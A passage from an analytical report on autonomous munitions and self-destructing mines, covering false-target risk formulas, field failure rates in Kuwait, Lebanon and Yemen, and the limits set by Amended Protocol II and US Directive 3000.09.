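The simple formula describes one pass over stationary objects. A munition that circles a small area scans the same objects repeatedly, and the effect on the risk depends on why the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose the munition passes over the 2-square-kilometre box ten times. If the classifier's errors are independent from one pass to the next, the chance of a false-target attack rises from 9.5% to about 62%, almost as high as for searching 20 square kilometres once. If it always classifies the same vehicle the same way, the nine extra passes add no risk.

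Real classifiers fall somewhere in between. Jacques considers three types of non-target, which the classifier wrongly accepts as targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, with an average of 10% over the mixture. An object the classifier has already rejected once is more likely to be of a type that is easy to reject, so the chance of a mistake on a second look falls only slightly, to 9.5%. He also expects a classifier to work better from some angles than others, and a circling munition keeps changing its angle.

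Moving traffic makes a long search worse, because it brings in vehicles that the munition has not seen before. If $f$ new vehicles enter the area per hour and the munition searches for $T$ hours, the chance of a false-target attack becomes

$$1 - e^{-p(dA + fT)}$$

Suppose a road brings 100 vehicles an hour into the 2-square-kilometre box. In five minutes, the risk rises from 9.5% to about 17%. In two hours it reaches 88%, well above the risk of one quick pass over an area ten times as large. A small engagement area therefore provides much less protection without a short time window. Brimstone searches for seconds, so traffic hardly affects its risk. A loitering munition looking for vehicles may search for hours. Harpy can search even longer, but its $f$ includes only radar transmitters that appear in the area, which are usually few.

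Decoys violate the assumption that false targets are scattered at random. An enemy puts them where the munition is likely to search and builds them to resemble the target, which raises both $d$ and $p$. If the classifier accepts a decoy half the time, a munition that meets ten of them has about one chance in a thousand of passing them all without attacking one. Decoys placed among houses draw attacks there and can harm civilians, while those in a desert only waste munitions. Researchers knew of the problem, since Schulz included decoys in the scenarios he used to test simulations of these weapons.

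### Why Britain added a laser to Brimstone

Britain ran into the formula's problem in practice soon after Brimstone entered service. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the missile had been difficult for military planners from the start, because it was a fire-and-forget weapon meant for massed armoured vehicles and Britain was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force obtained urgent funding for a new seeker that would put a person in control of the attack and reduce the risk of targeting errors and collateral damage. FlightGlobal (2011) described the original radar seeker as incompatible with the rules of engagement. The new version, which entered service in 2008, let crews positively identify targets.

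Jacques's analysis shows why a missile suited to one war could be so unsuitable for another. When several true targets are present at a density $b$ and the munition recognizes each with probability $r$, the chance that its first attack, if it makes one, is on a true target is

$$\frac{rb}{rb + pd}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and the same invented non-targets as before, more than 99% of attacks in the path of a Soviet tank division with 10 tanks per square kilometre would be on tanks. With one enemy vehicle in every 100 square kilometres, the figure falls to 14%, even though the missile, its software and the number of civilian vehicles are the same.

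That calculation still assumes that the sensor can usually distinguish the two kinds of vehicle. Defense Media Network points out that a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents produce much the same signal on Brimstone's radar. No threshold can separate objects that produce the same signal. Shrinking the kill box would have reduced the number of wrong vehicles in it, but if it held one insurgent's truck and one bus, the missile would still be as likely to hit the bus as the truck. Britain therefore added laser guidance, in which a crew member watches the vehicle and keeps a laser on it while the missile homes in on the reflected light.

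Brimstone kept its autonomous mode with the new seeker. Flight International reported some time later that most British Brimstones still had the radar-only seeker. The *2023 Brimstone datasheet* from MBDA, the missile's manufacturer, lists three modes: laser guidance for static targets, laser and radar together for fast-moving vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. The missile remains in service on Britain's Typhoon aircraft, according to Think Defence, a British defence website.

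British crews used the fire-and-forget mode in Libya in 2011. Defense Media Network reproduces an official account of a mission near the desert town of Sebha, where NATO had located a large concentration of the regime's armoured vehicles. Tornado aircraft fired about two dozen missiles in a salvo, with radar guiding each to a separate target, the first use of this technique in combat. The conditions were about as close to those the missile was originally designed for as could be expected in a war against Gaddafi's forces, with many tanks close together and presumably few other vehicles.

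There is little evidence of how well the salvo worked. According to the account, seven or eight vehicles were seen burning and others were very likely destroyed or badly damaged, but it does not list what each missile hit. MBDA claimed a success rate above 98% in Afghanistan and Libya, which FlightGlobal repeated in 2011. That figure mostly reflects attacks in which a person had picked the vehicle, because before the Sebha mission crews had fired their missiles one at a time with laser guidance.

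### How many attacks a salvo can make

However badly its classifier performs, a single-warhead munition can attack only once. Let $x_i$ be the number of attacks that munition $i$ makes, which is either 0 or 1. For a salvo of $N$ munitions the total is

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N \le N$$

This limit holds without any assumption about traffic, decoys or software, and it is the only hard guarantee the mathematics provides. A commander who launches one Brimstone knows that it can cause at most one explosion in the wrong place. But the guarantee only limits the number of attacks, and a single attack on a full bus can kill many people.

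The guarantee weakens with every munition added. Brimstones come in racks of three, and Mulholland gives 12 as a jet's maximum load, so one aircraft can make at most 12 attacks. The Sebha salvo could make at most about two dozen. LOCAAS was supposed to be cheap so that the Air Force could launch it in large numbers, which would have raised the maximum further.

How a salvo behaves below its ceiling depends on how the munitions divide the ground. Brimstone allows several arrangements. In Mulholland's "area attack", the missiles are assigned different search areas. In a "point attack", they all search the same area. In a "column attack", each missile counts along the line of vehicles and attacks a different one. The table below applies the earlier invented example ($d$ = 5, $p$ = 0.01) to 20 square kilometres with no true target in them. It assumes that munitions do not detect each other's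 attacks and that one can attack an object that another has already attacked.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one false-target attack | Average number of false-target attacks | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One munition searches everything | 63% | 0.63 | 1 |
| Ten munitions search 2 km² each | 63% | 0.95 | 10 |
| Ten search everything, with independent errors | Over 99.9% | 6.3 | 10 |
| Ten search everything, with identical errors | 63% | 6.3 | 10 |

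In the second row, each of the ten munitions has a risk of only 9.5%, because it searches only 2 square kilometres. Together they still search all 20, so the chance that something goes wrong is the same as when one munition searches the whole area. A limit on the area per munition restricts a salvo only if there is also a limit on the total area.

The last two rows have the same average but different consequences. With independent errors, at least one false-target attack is almost certain, and the munitions will probably strike several different objects. With identical errors, there is a 37% chance that none of the ten munitions attacks a false target and a 63% chance that all of them do. If they follow the same route, they all attack the same object, unless the first attack destroys it, in which case they attack the objects in turn.

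Munitions from one production line run the same software, so their errors are at least partly shared. In Jacques's case with three types of non-target, the chance of a false report on an unknown object is 10%. If one munition has already reported the object as a target, the chance that a second makes the same mistake rises to 14.5%, because the object is then more likely to be of a confusing type. This increase reflects only the mix of types, and two copies of the same classifier that view the same vehicle from the same side might agree almost every time. Jacques therefore recommends sending munitions along offset routes or from different directions, though he acknowledges that this reduces the correlation between their errors without eliminating it.

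Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of letting a munition attack only after a second one has confirmed the target. Jacques simulated this with two munitions. With a high false-target attack rate of 0.05 per square kilometre and a fairly weak warhead, confirmation raised the chance of success from 14% to 38%. With a low rate and a stronger warhead, it reduced the chance slightly, from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. But he assumed that the two munitions erred independently, so that a 10% error rate would fall to 1%. With the correlation from his own example it would fall to 1.45%, and with identical errors it would stay at 10%.

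A radio link between munitions can spread a mistake as well as catch one. Gillen simulated munitions that call others to a target they have found, to try to make up for weak warheads. This helped, but it could not compensate for a higher rate of false-target attacks. If one munition mistakes a non-target for a missile launcher and sends out the object's position, others leave their own search areas for a place with no real target. Gillen compares this to a colony of ants after one of them has mistaken poison for food. The munitions that arrive attack the object if their classifiers also accept it. If they see nothing to attack, they fly straight for another twenty seconds and expire.

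## 1991 to 2026: self-destruct mechanisms in treaties and in the field

A time limit makes the ground safe again only if the munition destroys or disables itself when the limit lapses. The 1991 Gulf War produced the first large body of evidence on how often that happens, because American forces had never before used so many self-destructing mines in combat.

### Mines in Kuwait

*Military Operations* (2002), a report by the congressional auditors now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), draws on the surviving records of the 1991 Gulf War. The armed services reported using 117,634 mines, all of them self-destructing scatterable types. Aircraft dropped all but 864 of them, in Gator cluster bombs. The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99%. At that rate, about 12 mines would have failed to self-destruct. The Pentagon added that the battery of any that failed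 would run down within 120 days, with a reliability above 99.999%.

Kuwait hired contractors to clear the battlefield. The American firm CMS took one of the seven sectors, about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase, and reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had not self-destructed.

Pentagon experts offered GAO three possible explanations. The mines might have malfunctioned or troops might have misused them, the failure rate might be higher than the Pentagon had reported, or American forces might have used many thousands more mines than the records showed. The last explanation alone cannot reconcile the number of failures with the 99.99% figure. At one failure in 10,000, 1,977 failures would require nearly 20 million mines, more than the entire American stockpile of about 19 million in 1990.

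In its formal reply, the US Department of Defense disputed the count. CMS had reported 746 RAAM anti-tank mines, but the Marines had fired only 432 in the war, so the Pentagon argued that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. There is clearly an error somewhere, which GAO could not resolve. The 185 ADAM mines on the list may also have been misidentified, since they would be 43% of all the ADAM mines the Marines fired. But even without the RAAM mines, 1,231 finds remain, about a hundred times what the claimed rate allows for the whole war. The Pentagon supplied no count of its own, and its project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation in 1992 and judged the contractor's methods and records thorough and accurate. GAO seems to have the stronger argument, at least on whether the official rate was roughly right.

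The count does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many mines fell in the sector. Dividing 1,977 by all the mines recorded as used in the war gives 1.7%. That is too low if mines also failed in the other six sectors and in Iraq, where aircraft had dropped Gators around suspected missile sites. It is too high if CMS misidentified objects or the services used more mines than they recorded. A 1998 Army field manual states that 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. That is at least 200 times the Pentagon's rate and is consistent with what CMS reported.

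The count also does not show how many of the mines could still explode. A mine with a broken timer and a flat battery has failed to self-destruct but has still self-deactivated. Former CMS staff told GAO that they had treated every mine as dangerous, and that more than a year after the war they had seen what they took to be Gators exploding with nobody near them. They suspected that the cause was the desert heat, which can be a danger even if the battery is flat.

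Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a failure. In a later test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed, or 12%. Twenty-four of those had never armed, some went off early, and the testers classed only one as a hazardous dud, or 0.2% of the total. A farmer or a clearance team cannot tell by looking which mines never armed and which one is hazardous. In a Gator test, one anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered, then activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

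The timers also protected American troops less than their designers had hoped. The Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, according to an Army report that GAO cites, and ground units later discovered they were driving through minefields. A commander who does not know where a minefield is or when its mines will self-destruct cannot plan around it. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines, but unidentified mines caused 46 casualties.

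### The limits in Amended Protocol II

States wrote numerical standards for these mechanisms into *Amended Protocol II* in 1996. The protocol entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Its technical annex sets two requirements for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft deliver:

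- At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a self-deactivation feature as a backup, so that at most 1 in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

Out of 1,000 such mines, up to 100 may therefore remain on day 31, but no more than one may still work on day 120. Under the protocol, anti-vehicle mines delivered in the same way need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

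The two figures together determine how good the backup has to be. Let $S$ be the event that self-destruction fails and $B$ the event that the backup fails. A mine is still live after 120 days only if both happen, so

$$P(S) \times P(B \mid S) \le 0.001$$

If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines, the most the protocol allows, the backup may fail in at most 1% of those mines. If self-destruction fails in only 1% of mines, the backup may fail in up to 10% of those.

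The term $P(B \mid S)$ is the failure rate of the backup among mines whose timer has already failed. A maker who tests the backup on ordinary mines measures $P(B)$, which equals $P(B \mid S)$ only if the failures are independent. Suppose that tests find the timer failing in 10% of mines and the backup in 1%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.1%, exactly the limit. But if a fifth of the backup failures come from a defect that also stops the timer, that defect alone leaves 0.2% of the mines live. Coincidental failures of both mechanisms add about 0.08%, for a total of about 0.28%, nearly three times the limit. If the defect accounts for all the backup failures, 1% of the mines stay live, ten times the limit, even though separate tests would still show failure rates of 10% and 1%.

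Some shared causes of failure are harmless, such as a battery that never starts, but others are dangerous. For example, a timer circuit that never runs may draw less current, so that the battery lasts longer than the designers intended in a mine that will not self-destruct.

### The number of tests a claim needs

A maker can try to show that a failure rate is low by testing many munitions without a single failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which requires

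$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Where the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Self-destruction under Amended Protocol II |
| 1% | 299 | The backup, if 10% of timers fail |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Both mechanisms together under Amended Protocol II |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | The Pentagon's claim for self-destruction |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | The Pentagon's claim for self-deactivation |

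A munition that meets the standard can easily fail such a test. If it fails 0.5% of the time, half the rate a 1% standard allows, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If the rules allow one failure, the test needs 473 trials.

Checking the 1-in-1,000 limit directly means laying 2,995 complete mines and waiting 120 days. Testing the backup separately costs less, because a tester who switches off the timers on purpose can check the backup's 1% limit with only 299 mines. But those mines have not been exposed to whatever would have made their timers fail in war, so the test misses the most important causes of failure, those that disable both the timer and the backup.

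Many tests supported the Pentagon's claims. GAO reports that almost 67,000 self-destructing mines were tested at a proving ground over 14 years and that none remained live. With 95% confidence, that rules out a rate of live mines above about 1 in 22,000 under the conditions of the range. It does not show that every timer worked, since a mine with a failed timer and a flat battery would also have passed. The tests were also far too few to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. In 2020 defense officials put the chance that an American anti-personnel mine would remain active after its set period at 6 in 1 million (The Washington Times, 2020). Showing that by testing alone would take about half a million mines without a failure. The officials probably multiplied separate estimates to get their figure, which is safe only if the failures are independent.

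### M85 in Lebanon

Mines were a small part of what CMS found in Kuwait. The firm also reported about 118,000 other unexploded American *submunitions*, the small explosive charges that a cluster bomb or shell releases over an area. These had no self-destruct mechanism. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reported that American submunitions killed at least 25 American personnel in the war.

Israel Military Industries had developed a submunition called the M85 to deal with this problem. It weighs about 300 grams, and an artillery shell carries 49 of them. It should explode on impact, but if it doesn't, a slow-burning delay should set it off a few seconds later. The M85 does not choose its targets, but it provides the best field evidence of how a self-destruct mechanism performs in war. Makers and armies claimed a failure rate below 1%, and several governments wanted a planned treaty on cluster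 munitions to exempt weapons that met such a standard.

King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, checked the claim on the ground in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the weapon in 2006. Israel had not released any figures on how many shells it fired or where. The researchers therefore worked out the number of shells at each site from the parts left behind, such as empty casings and the base units that detach in flight. They then multiplied by 49 and compared the total with the unexploded submunitions that clearance teams had found on and below the surface. Three sites gave firm results:

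| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Unexploded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

These figures leave out submunitions from shells that opened too low or not at all. At the last site, three such shells left another 43 unexploded submunitions. Including them raises the rate there to 25%, which is the more relevant figure for people who live nearby.

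The sample is biased in the other direction, because a shell whose submunitions all exploded left no site for clearance teams to survey. This could inflate the average a good deal, but it does little to support the 1% claim. If each submunition had an independent 1% chance of failing, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more of its 49 unexploded. Failures within a shell may well share a cause, however, so the three sites could come from an unusually bad group of shells. King and colleagues did not try to estimate an average for the whole of Lebanon. Another clearance organization estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3% at a different site, though it expected a fuller search to find more unexploded submunitions.

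Weaker evidence from Britain's experience in Iraq in 2003 supports the same conclusion. British forces fired 102,802 submunitions in 2,098 shells. Their commanders had assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, which would have left about 760 unexploded. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked in the area recalled finding two to four unexploded submunitions per shell, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in total. But this estimate relies on one man's memory, and nobody recorded the finds systematically.

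In Lebanon, the M85 failed less often than the older American submunitions, which had no self-destruct mechanism. King and colleagues caution that the M85's better materials or younger age might explain some of the difference. Officials in Lebanon considered 25% a realistic failure rate for all types of submunition together.

The M85's main fuze and its self-destruct backup use the same detonator and depend on the same arming sequence, in which the spin of the shell moves parts of the fuze into position. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before either system is ready, any of which disables both. They also found fuzes in which the self-destruct delay had burned as intended but the shared detonator had not fired.

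An M85 that has failed to arm is also dangerous, because rough handling can complete the interrupted arming sequence. Disposal teams can make some simpler types safe by hand, but the self-destruct mechanism prevents them from doing this with an armed M85. In April 2007 a buried M85 killed a woman in the village of Aynata when she disturbed it while working in her garden.

### Why tests on a range mislead

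The formula for zero-failure tests assumes that the trials resemble use in war. On a range, they usually differ in three ways:

- **Ground.** Testers often fire submunitions onto hard ground, where the impact fuze works well and the self-destruct mechanism rarely has anything to do. The test then gives little information about the mechanism. Soft soil and plants cushion the impact, while mines have other problems. Sand can bury them, and concrete can break them apart.
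- **Age.** Manufacturers naturally test new munitions, but armies may store them for decades. King and colleagues note that pyrotechnic parts, including self-destruct delays, tend to age faster than the rest.
- **Damage.** Submunitions can jam against one another as they leave the shell, collide in the air or take fragments from a neighbour that explodes early. In Norwegian tests, M85s failed more often when the shell spun faster, which happens when the crew uses a larger propellant charge to reach a greater range.

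More trials under the same conditions do not show how a submunition will perform under different ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a submunition fails 0.1% of the time on hard ground and 10% of the time on soft ground. It has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials on hard ground without a failure. If 30% of the submunitions used in a war then land on soft ground, about 3.1% of the total will fail, three times the 1% rate that the test appeared to rule out.

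Conditions in Lebanon were favourable by these standards. The M85s there were 16 years old and well stored, the ground was mostly hard, and trained crews fired them from home territory under little threat.

### The exemption for sensor-fuzed weapons

The states that negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 did not adopt a maximum failure rate. They banned cluster munitions in general and, in Article 2(2)(c), excluded from the definition any weapon that has all five of these features, set out in the treaty text that GICHD's *Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009) reprints:

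- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

This describes *sensor-fuzed weapons*, whose submunitions scan the ground for a vehicle as they descend. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, carries two such submunitions. They are autonomous munitions that can attack only within a very small area and for a matter of seconds. The treaty exempts a weapon from the ban only if it meets all three conditions: a limit on the number of attacks it can make, a sensor and a self-destruct mechanism.

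The main argument for the exemption is that each shell carries so few submunitions. If both weapons failed 10% of the time, a shell with two submunitions would leave an unexploded one on the ground in about one firing in five, whereas an M85 shell would leave an average of about five per firing. A child is also less likely to pick up an object that weighs over four kilograms. Norwegian People's Aid, the demining organization that published the M85 study, reissued it after Lithuania left the convention. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) rejects the claim that any submunition can achieve a failure rate as low as 1% in combat, but lists sensor-fuzed weapons among the acceptable alternatives to cluster munitions.

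Critics can point out that the treaty requires only certain features, so a state may keep a weapon whose self-destruct mechanism often fails. Supporters can fairly reply that an inspector can verify features by taking a weapon apart, while experience with the M85 showed how hard it is to verify a failure rate. A more serious objection is that the exemption does little to prevent attacks on the wrong object. The submunition must be designed to engage a single target object, but the treaty does not require it to be able to distinguish a tank from a bus.

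King and colleagues expressly did not consider weapons with a few large, target-seeking submunitions, so the M85 evidence does not settle how reliably those weapons self-destruct. An electronic self-destruct mechanism need not share an arming sequence with the main fuze, but it can still share a power source or a damaged circuit.

### CBU-105 in Yemen

This technology came closest to a field test in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition used the American CBU-105 from 2015. The bomb releases ten canisters, each containing four disc-shaped submunitions that search for vehicles. With 40 submunitions, the CBU-105 does not qualify for the exemption. The World (2015) reported that the bomb had at first seemed to escape the ban because of its safeguards, but that weapons experts and campaigners agreed it was a cluster bomb. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia has joined the convention.

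The manufacturer, Textron, advertised two redundant self-destruct modes and a timed self-deactivation that would leave "a clean battlefield", in a company document quoted by Truthout. The American government claimed a failure rate below 1%, according to Human Rights Watch. American law allowed exports only of cluster munitions that met this standard. In 2011 a Pentagon agency named this weapon as the only one with a compliant submunition, according to Human Rights Watch (2015).

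Investigators nevertheless found unexploded submunitions. A photograph published by Human Rights Watch shows a canister at al-Amar, in northern Yemen, from an attack in April 2015, with two of its four submunitions still attached. Human Rights Watch (2016) documented another canister with two still attached, from a February 2016 attack on a cement factory's quarry in Amran. In all, it had evidence of such failures from at least three attacks, according to its statement reprinted in Eurasia Review's *Yemen*.

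These finds prove that the safeguards can fail in combat. Without knowing how many bombs the coalition dropped, though, nobody can say whether the overall failure rate was above or below 1%. Two unexploded submunitions are 5% of the load of one bomb, but 1% of the load of five. Investigators also had reason to go where people had reported remnants, so the sites they visited may not be typical. It is also impossible to tell from the photographs whether the self-deactivation feature had worked.

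They are more informative about how the weapon failed. A submunition that never leaves its canister may never begin the sequence that its self-destruct modes depend on, in which case two modes are no better than one. A single faulty canister can also disable several submunitions together, so forty submunitions from one bomb provide less evidence than forty independent trials.

### American landmine policy

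The United States has long judged whether mines are acceptable by whether they self-destruct. According to GAO, a 1996 presidential directive restricted the M14 and M16, older US anti-personnel mines without timers, to the defence of Korea and mine-clearance training. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States never joined, prohibits anti-personnel mines with or without timers.

Later presidents have disagreed about the mines that do have timers. The Obama administration gave up producing anti-personnel mines in 2014 and ruled out using them outside Korea. The first Trump administration reversed this in January 2020, letting commanders use mines outside Korea if they self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup. According to TRT World's *White House announces US to limit use of anti-personnel landmines*, the Biden administration again limited their use to Korea in June 2022 and promised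 to work towards destroying whatever part of the stockpile of about 3 million mines was not needed there.

The Biden administration itself made an exception in November 2024, when it agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine and defended them as "non-persistent". Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch objected that self-deactivation is "not enough" because deminers have to assume that any explosive object may explode (The Moscow Times, 2024). American military practice supports her. Under the disposal procedure GAO describes for Gators, teams stay away for 22 days (the longest timer setting, 15 days, plus half as much again) and then normally blow the mines up from a distance. The timers reduce the number of mines that people have to clear, but they do not make the remaining mines quicker or safer to clear.

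In a memo of 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Common Dreams reported that one of his aims for the replacement was to lift the geographic limits on use. Under the memo, until a new policy is in place, the Pentagon will still use remotely delivered anti-personnel mines only if they have self-destruction and self-deactivation features that comply with *Amended Protocol II*. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have also loosened their limits by leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines.

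The United States may have used scatterable mines again. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, cites weapons experts who reported that American aircraft dropped anti-tank mines over a village near Shiraz in Iran in March 2026. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, a Common Dreams article, describes a more cautious account in the yearly monitoring report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which refers to images indicating that American forces "may have used" Gator anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas. If they did, the stricter rules of *Amended Protocol II* did not cover those mines, because they were not anti-personnel mines. FCNL also warns that the timers can set off the mines hours or days later with civilians nearby.

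Any Gators dropped in 2026 would have been old. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that the United States last produced anti-personnel mines in 1997 and that the failure rates of those sent to Ukraine are now unpredictable and often unknown. The 67,000 proving-ground tests ended by 2002, so they don't measure how another quarter of a century in storage has affected the timers.

The Army is meanwhile making large minefields easier to lay. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, July 2026) reports trials of an autonomous version of the Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. At the Pentagon's claimed failure rate, about one full load in ten would leave one mine that failed to self-destruct. At the rate in the Army's 1998 manual, every full load would leave 19 to 48.

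## 2012 to 2026: the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The treaty rules on self-destruction mostly concern explosives left on the ground. The first detailed public rules for munitions still in the air looking for a target came in an internal US policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch, no other government had then published such a detailed policy. The department reissued the directive in 2017 without substantive changes and replaced it with a revised text in January 2023.

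The directive binds the people who design, buy, test and use weapons for the American military. It does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Unlike a party to a treaty, the department can rewrite the directive without anyone else's consent.

### The time and area clause

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, compares the two texts line by line. He led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first one and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. These differences matter most for the limits on a munition:

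| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the requirement | Testing, training and procedures "will ensure" that weapons comply | They "will provide sufficient confidence" |
| Time window | Weapons complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions | Same |
| Engagement area | No requirement | Weapons also complete engagements within an intended geographic area |
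| Other constraints | No requirement | "Environmental and operational constraints", without a list |
| Weapon unable to comply | Stops the engagement or "seeks" operator input before continuing | Stops the engagement or "obtains" operator input before continuing |
| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start choosing targets | No specific rule |
| Risk to non-targets | No separate check | Senior officials check it before development |

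The area requirement is the biggest change. Scharre concludes that it stops the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Human Rights Watch welcomes it, although it criticizes most of the directive. With only a time limit, a flying munition can still search a large area. At 200 km/h, with a sensor that covers a strip 2 km wide, it can search 200 square kilometres in half an hour.

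But the directive sets no maximum area or time, and leaves both to the intentions of the commander and operator. A commander who intends a munition to search 1,000 square kilometres for nine hours complies as fully as one who gives it 2 square kilometres and five minutes. With the invented classifier and traffic used earlier for search munitions, if neither munition found a real target, the first would almost certainly attack a false one and the second would have about a 17% chance of doing so. The clause requires the weapon to keep to its commander's plan, which is subject only to the general duty to take appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

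The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when an enemy jams the radio link. Under the 2012 wording, a munition that requested input and received no answer could arguably continue its attack, because it had sought input. The 2023 wording requires it to break off the attack unless an answer arrives.

Scharre describes "sufficient confidence" as softer than "ensure". It is also more realistic, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will behave as intended. But the directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient, whereas *Amended Protocol II* sets percentages that mines must meet. The 2023 text sets no threshold itself, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expects to help determine how safe a weapon has to be.

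Removing the lost-link rule may matter less than it seems, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails needs senior approval under both texts. It needed approval under the 2012 text because it broke the conditions for semi-autonomous weapons, and it needs approval under the 2023 text because it has an autonomous mode. However, the 2023 text no longer includes a plain instruction to designers about link loss, the failure that an enemy can most easily cause.

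### Matters left to each weapon programme

Neither version mentions self-destruction, self-neutralization or self-deactivation. A munition meets the directive's requirement if it breaks off its attack when the time window closes, whatever happens to it afterwards. The directive also excludes mines and unexploded ordnance, so it no longer applies to a munition that then crashes in a field without exploding, even though the munition is a danger to the farmer. The programme office's requirements and any treaty that covers the weapon determine whether it has a self-destruct mechanism and how reliable that mechanism must be.

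The directive also sets no general restriction on the target class. Before development starts, officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Scharre considers this an important addition because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. But here too the standard is that the weapon acts as the commander and operator intend, and the directive sets no maximum rate of attacks on false targets. A programme may choose people as the target class if the weapon passes senior review. The 2023 text makes it harder to change the class later, since a weapon needs a new review if its intended targets "substantially differ" from those the officials approved.

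The directive does not mention the engagement count. It could fall under the "operational constraints" that the 2023 text leaves open, but a programme could ignore it without breaking an explicit rule. So the office in charge of a new loitering munition has to decide how large an area and how long a window the operator may set, how closely the munition must keep to them, which objects go on the target list, how often the classifier may be wrong, and how many munitions one order may launch.

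The officials verify the time and area limits in the design before formal development. Their checklist before fielding does not repeat this check, but it does require tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Those tests ought to cover a munition that loses satellite navigation near the edge of its permitted area, but the checklist does not mention that case.

### Unintended engagements and failures

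The directive's stated purpose includes reducing failures that could lead to *unintended engagements*. In the 2023 text, the Department of Defense uses this term for both force against unintended targets and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

This definition covers mistakes by the weapon but does not always cover mistakes by the commander. If a munition dives on a decoy beside a farmhouse, that is an unintended engagement. But if a commander sends munitions against every vehicle on a road and one hits a bus, the munition has done what he intended, even though the attack may well be unlawful.

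Human Rights Watch objects to a change in the wording. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended people and objects, whereas the new one covers only force used "against" them. The organization fears the department will no longer try to avoid weapons that damage civilian infrastructure without aiming at it. A Pentagon official replied at a briefing that the change was meant to broaden the definition to cover anything the weapon was not designed to target. Both definitions include excessive collateral damage, so the new one still covers much of the harm that worries Human Rights Watch.

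A *failure* is any loss of intended function, real or perceived. The directive lists these causes:

- human error and faulty interaction between people and machines
- malfunctions, software errors and degraded communications
- cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain
- jamming, spoofing (false signals), decoys and other enemy countermeasures
- unanticipated situations on the battlefield

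About half of these are enemy actions, which are hard to express as a failure rate. Timers break at random in a certain share of munitions, but an enemy who learns which decoy works will build more.

The 2023 text adds that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean never engaging targets. Kish and colleagues handled the same trade-off by capping the probability of a false attack. The directive also requires a cap but leaves others to set its level.

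### What a failing weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre had suggested how to think about that level in a 2016 report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He argued that the damage from a failing weapon depends on what it can do before a person can stop it. A weapon that rarely fails may therefore be more dangerous than one that fails often, if the first can keep attacking for hours and the second can attack only once.

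A simple formula shows how the limits on a munition affect this quantity. Suppose a group of munitions shares a fault that makes it attack wrong objects at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour. A person needs a time $\tau$ to notice and stop it, the time window has $w$ left to run, and the group can make at most $N$ attacks. If each attack does harm $h$, the total damage is roughly

$$D \approx h \times \min\bigl(N,\ \lambda \times \min(\tau, w)\bigr)$$

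Suppose thirty munitions between them attack a wrong vehicle every two minutes (these figures are also invented). If an operator notices and stops them after six minutes, they will have made three wrong attacks. If the enemy has jammed the link, $\tau$ is in effect infinite and only the window matters. A one-hour window allows all thirty attacks, and a twenty-minute window allows ten. If halving the engagement area also halves the number of vehicles the munitions meet, the ten become about five. If the commander launches only four munitions, there can be at most four wrong attacks.

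A limit helps only if the fault leaves it working:

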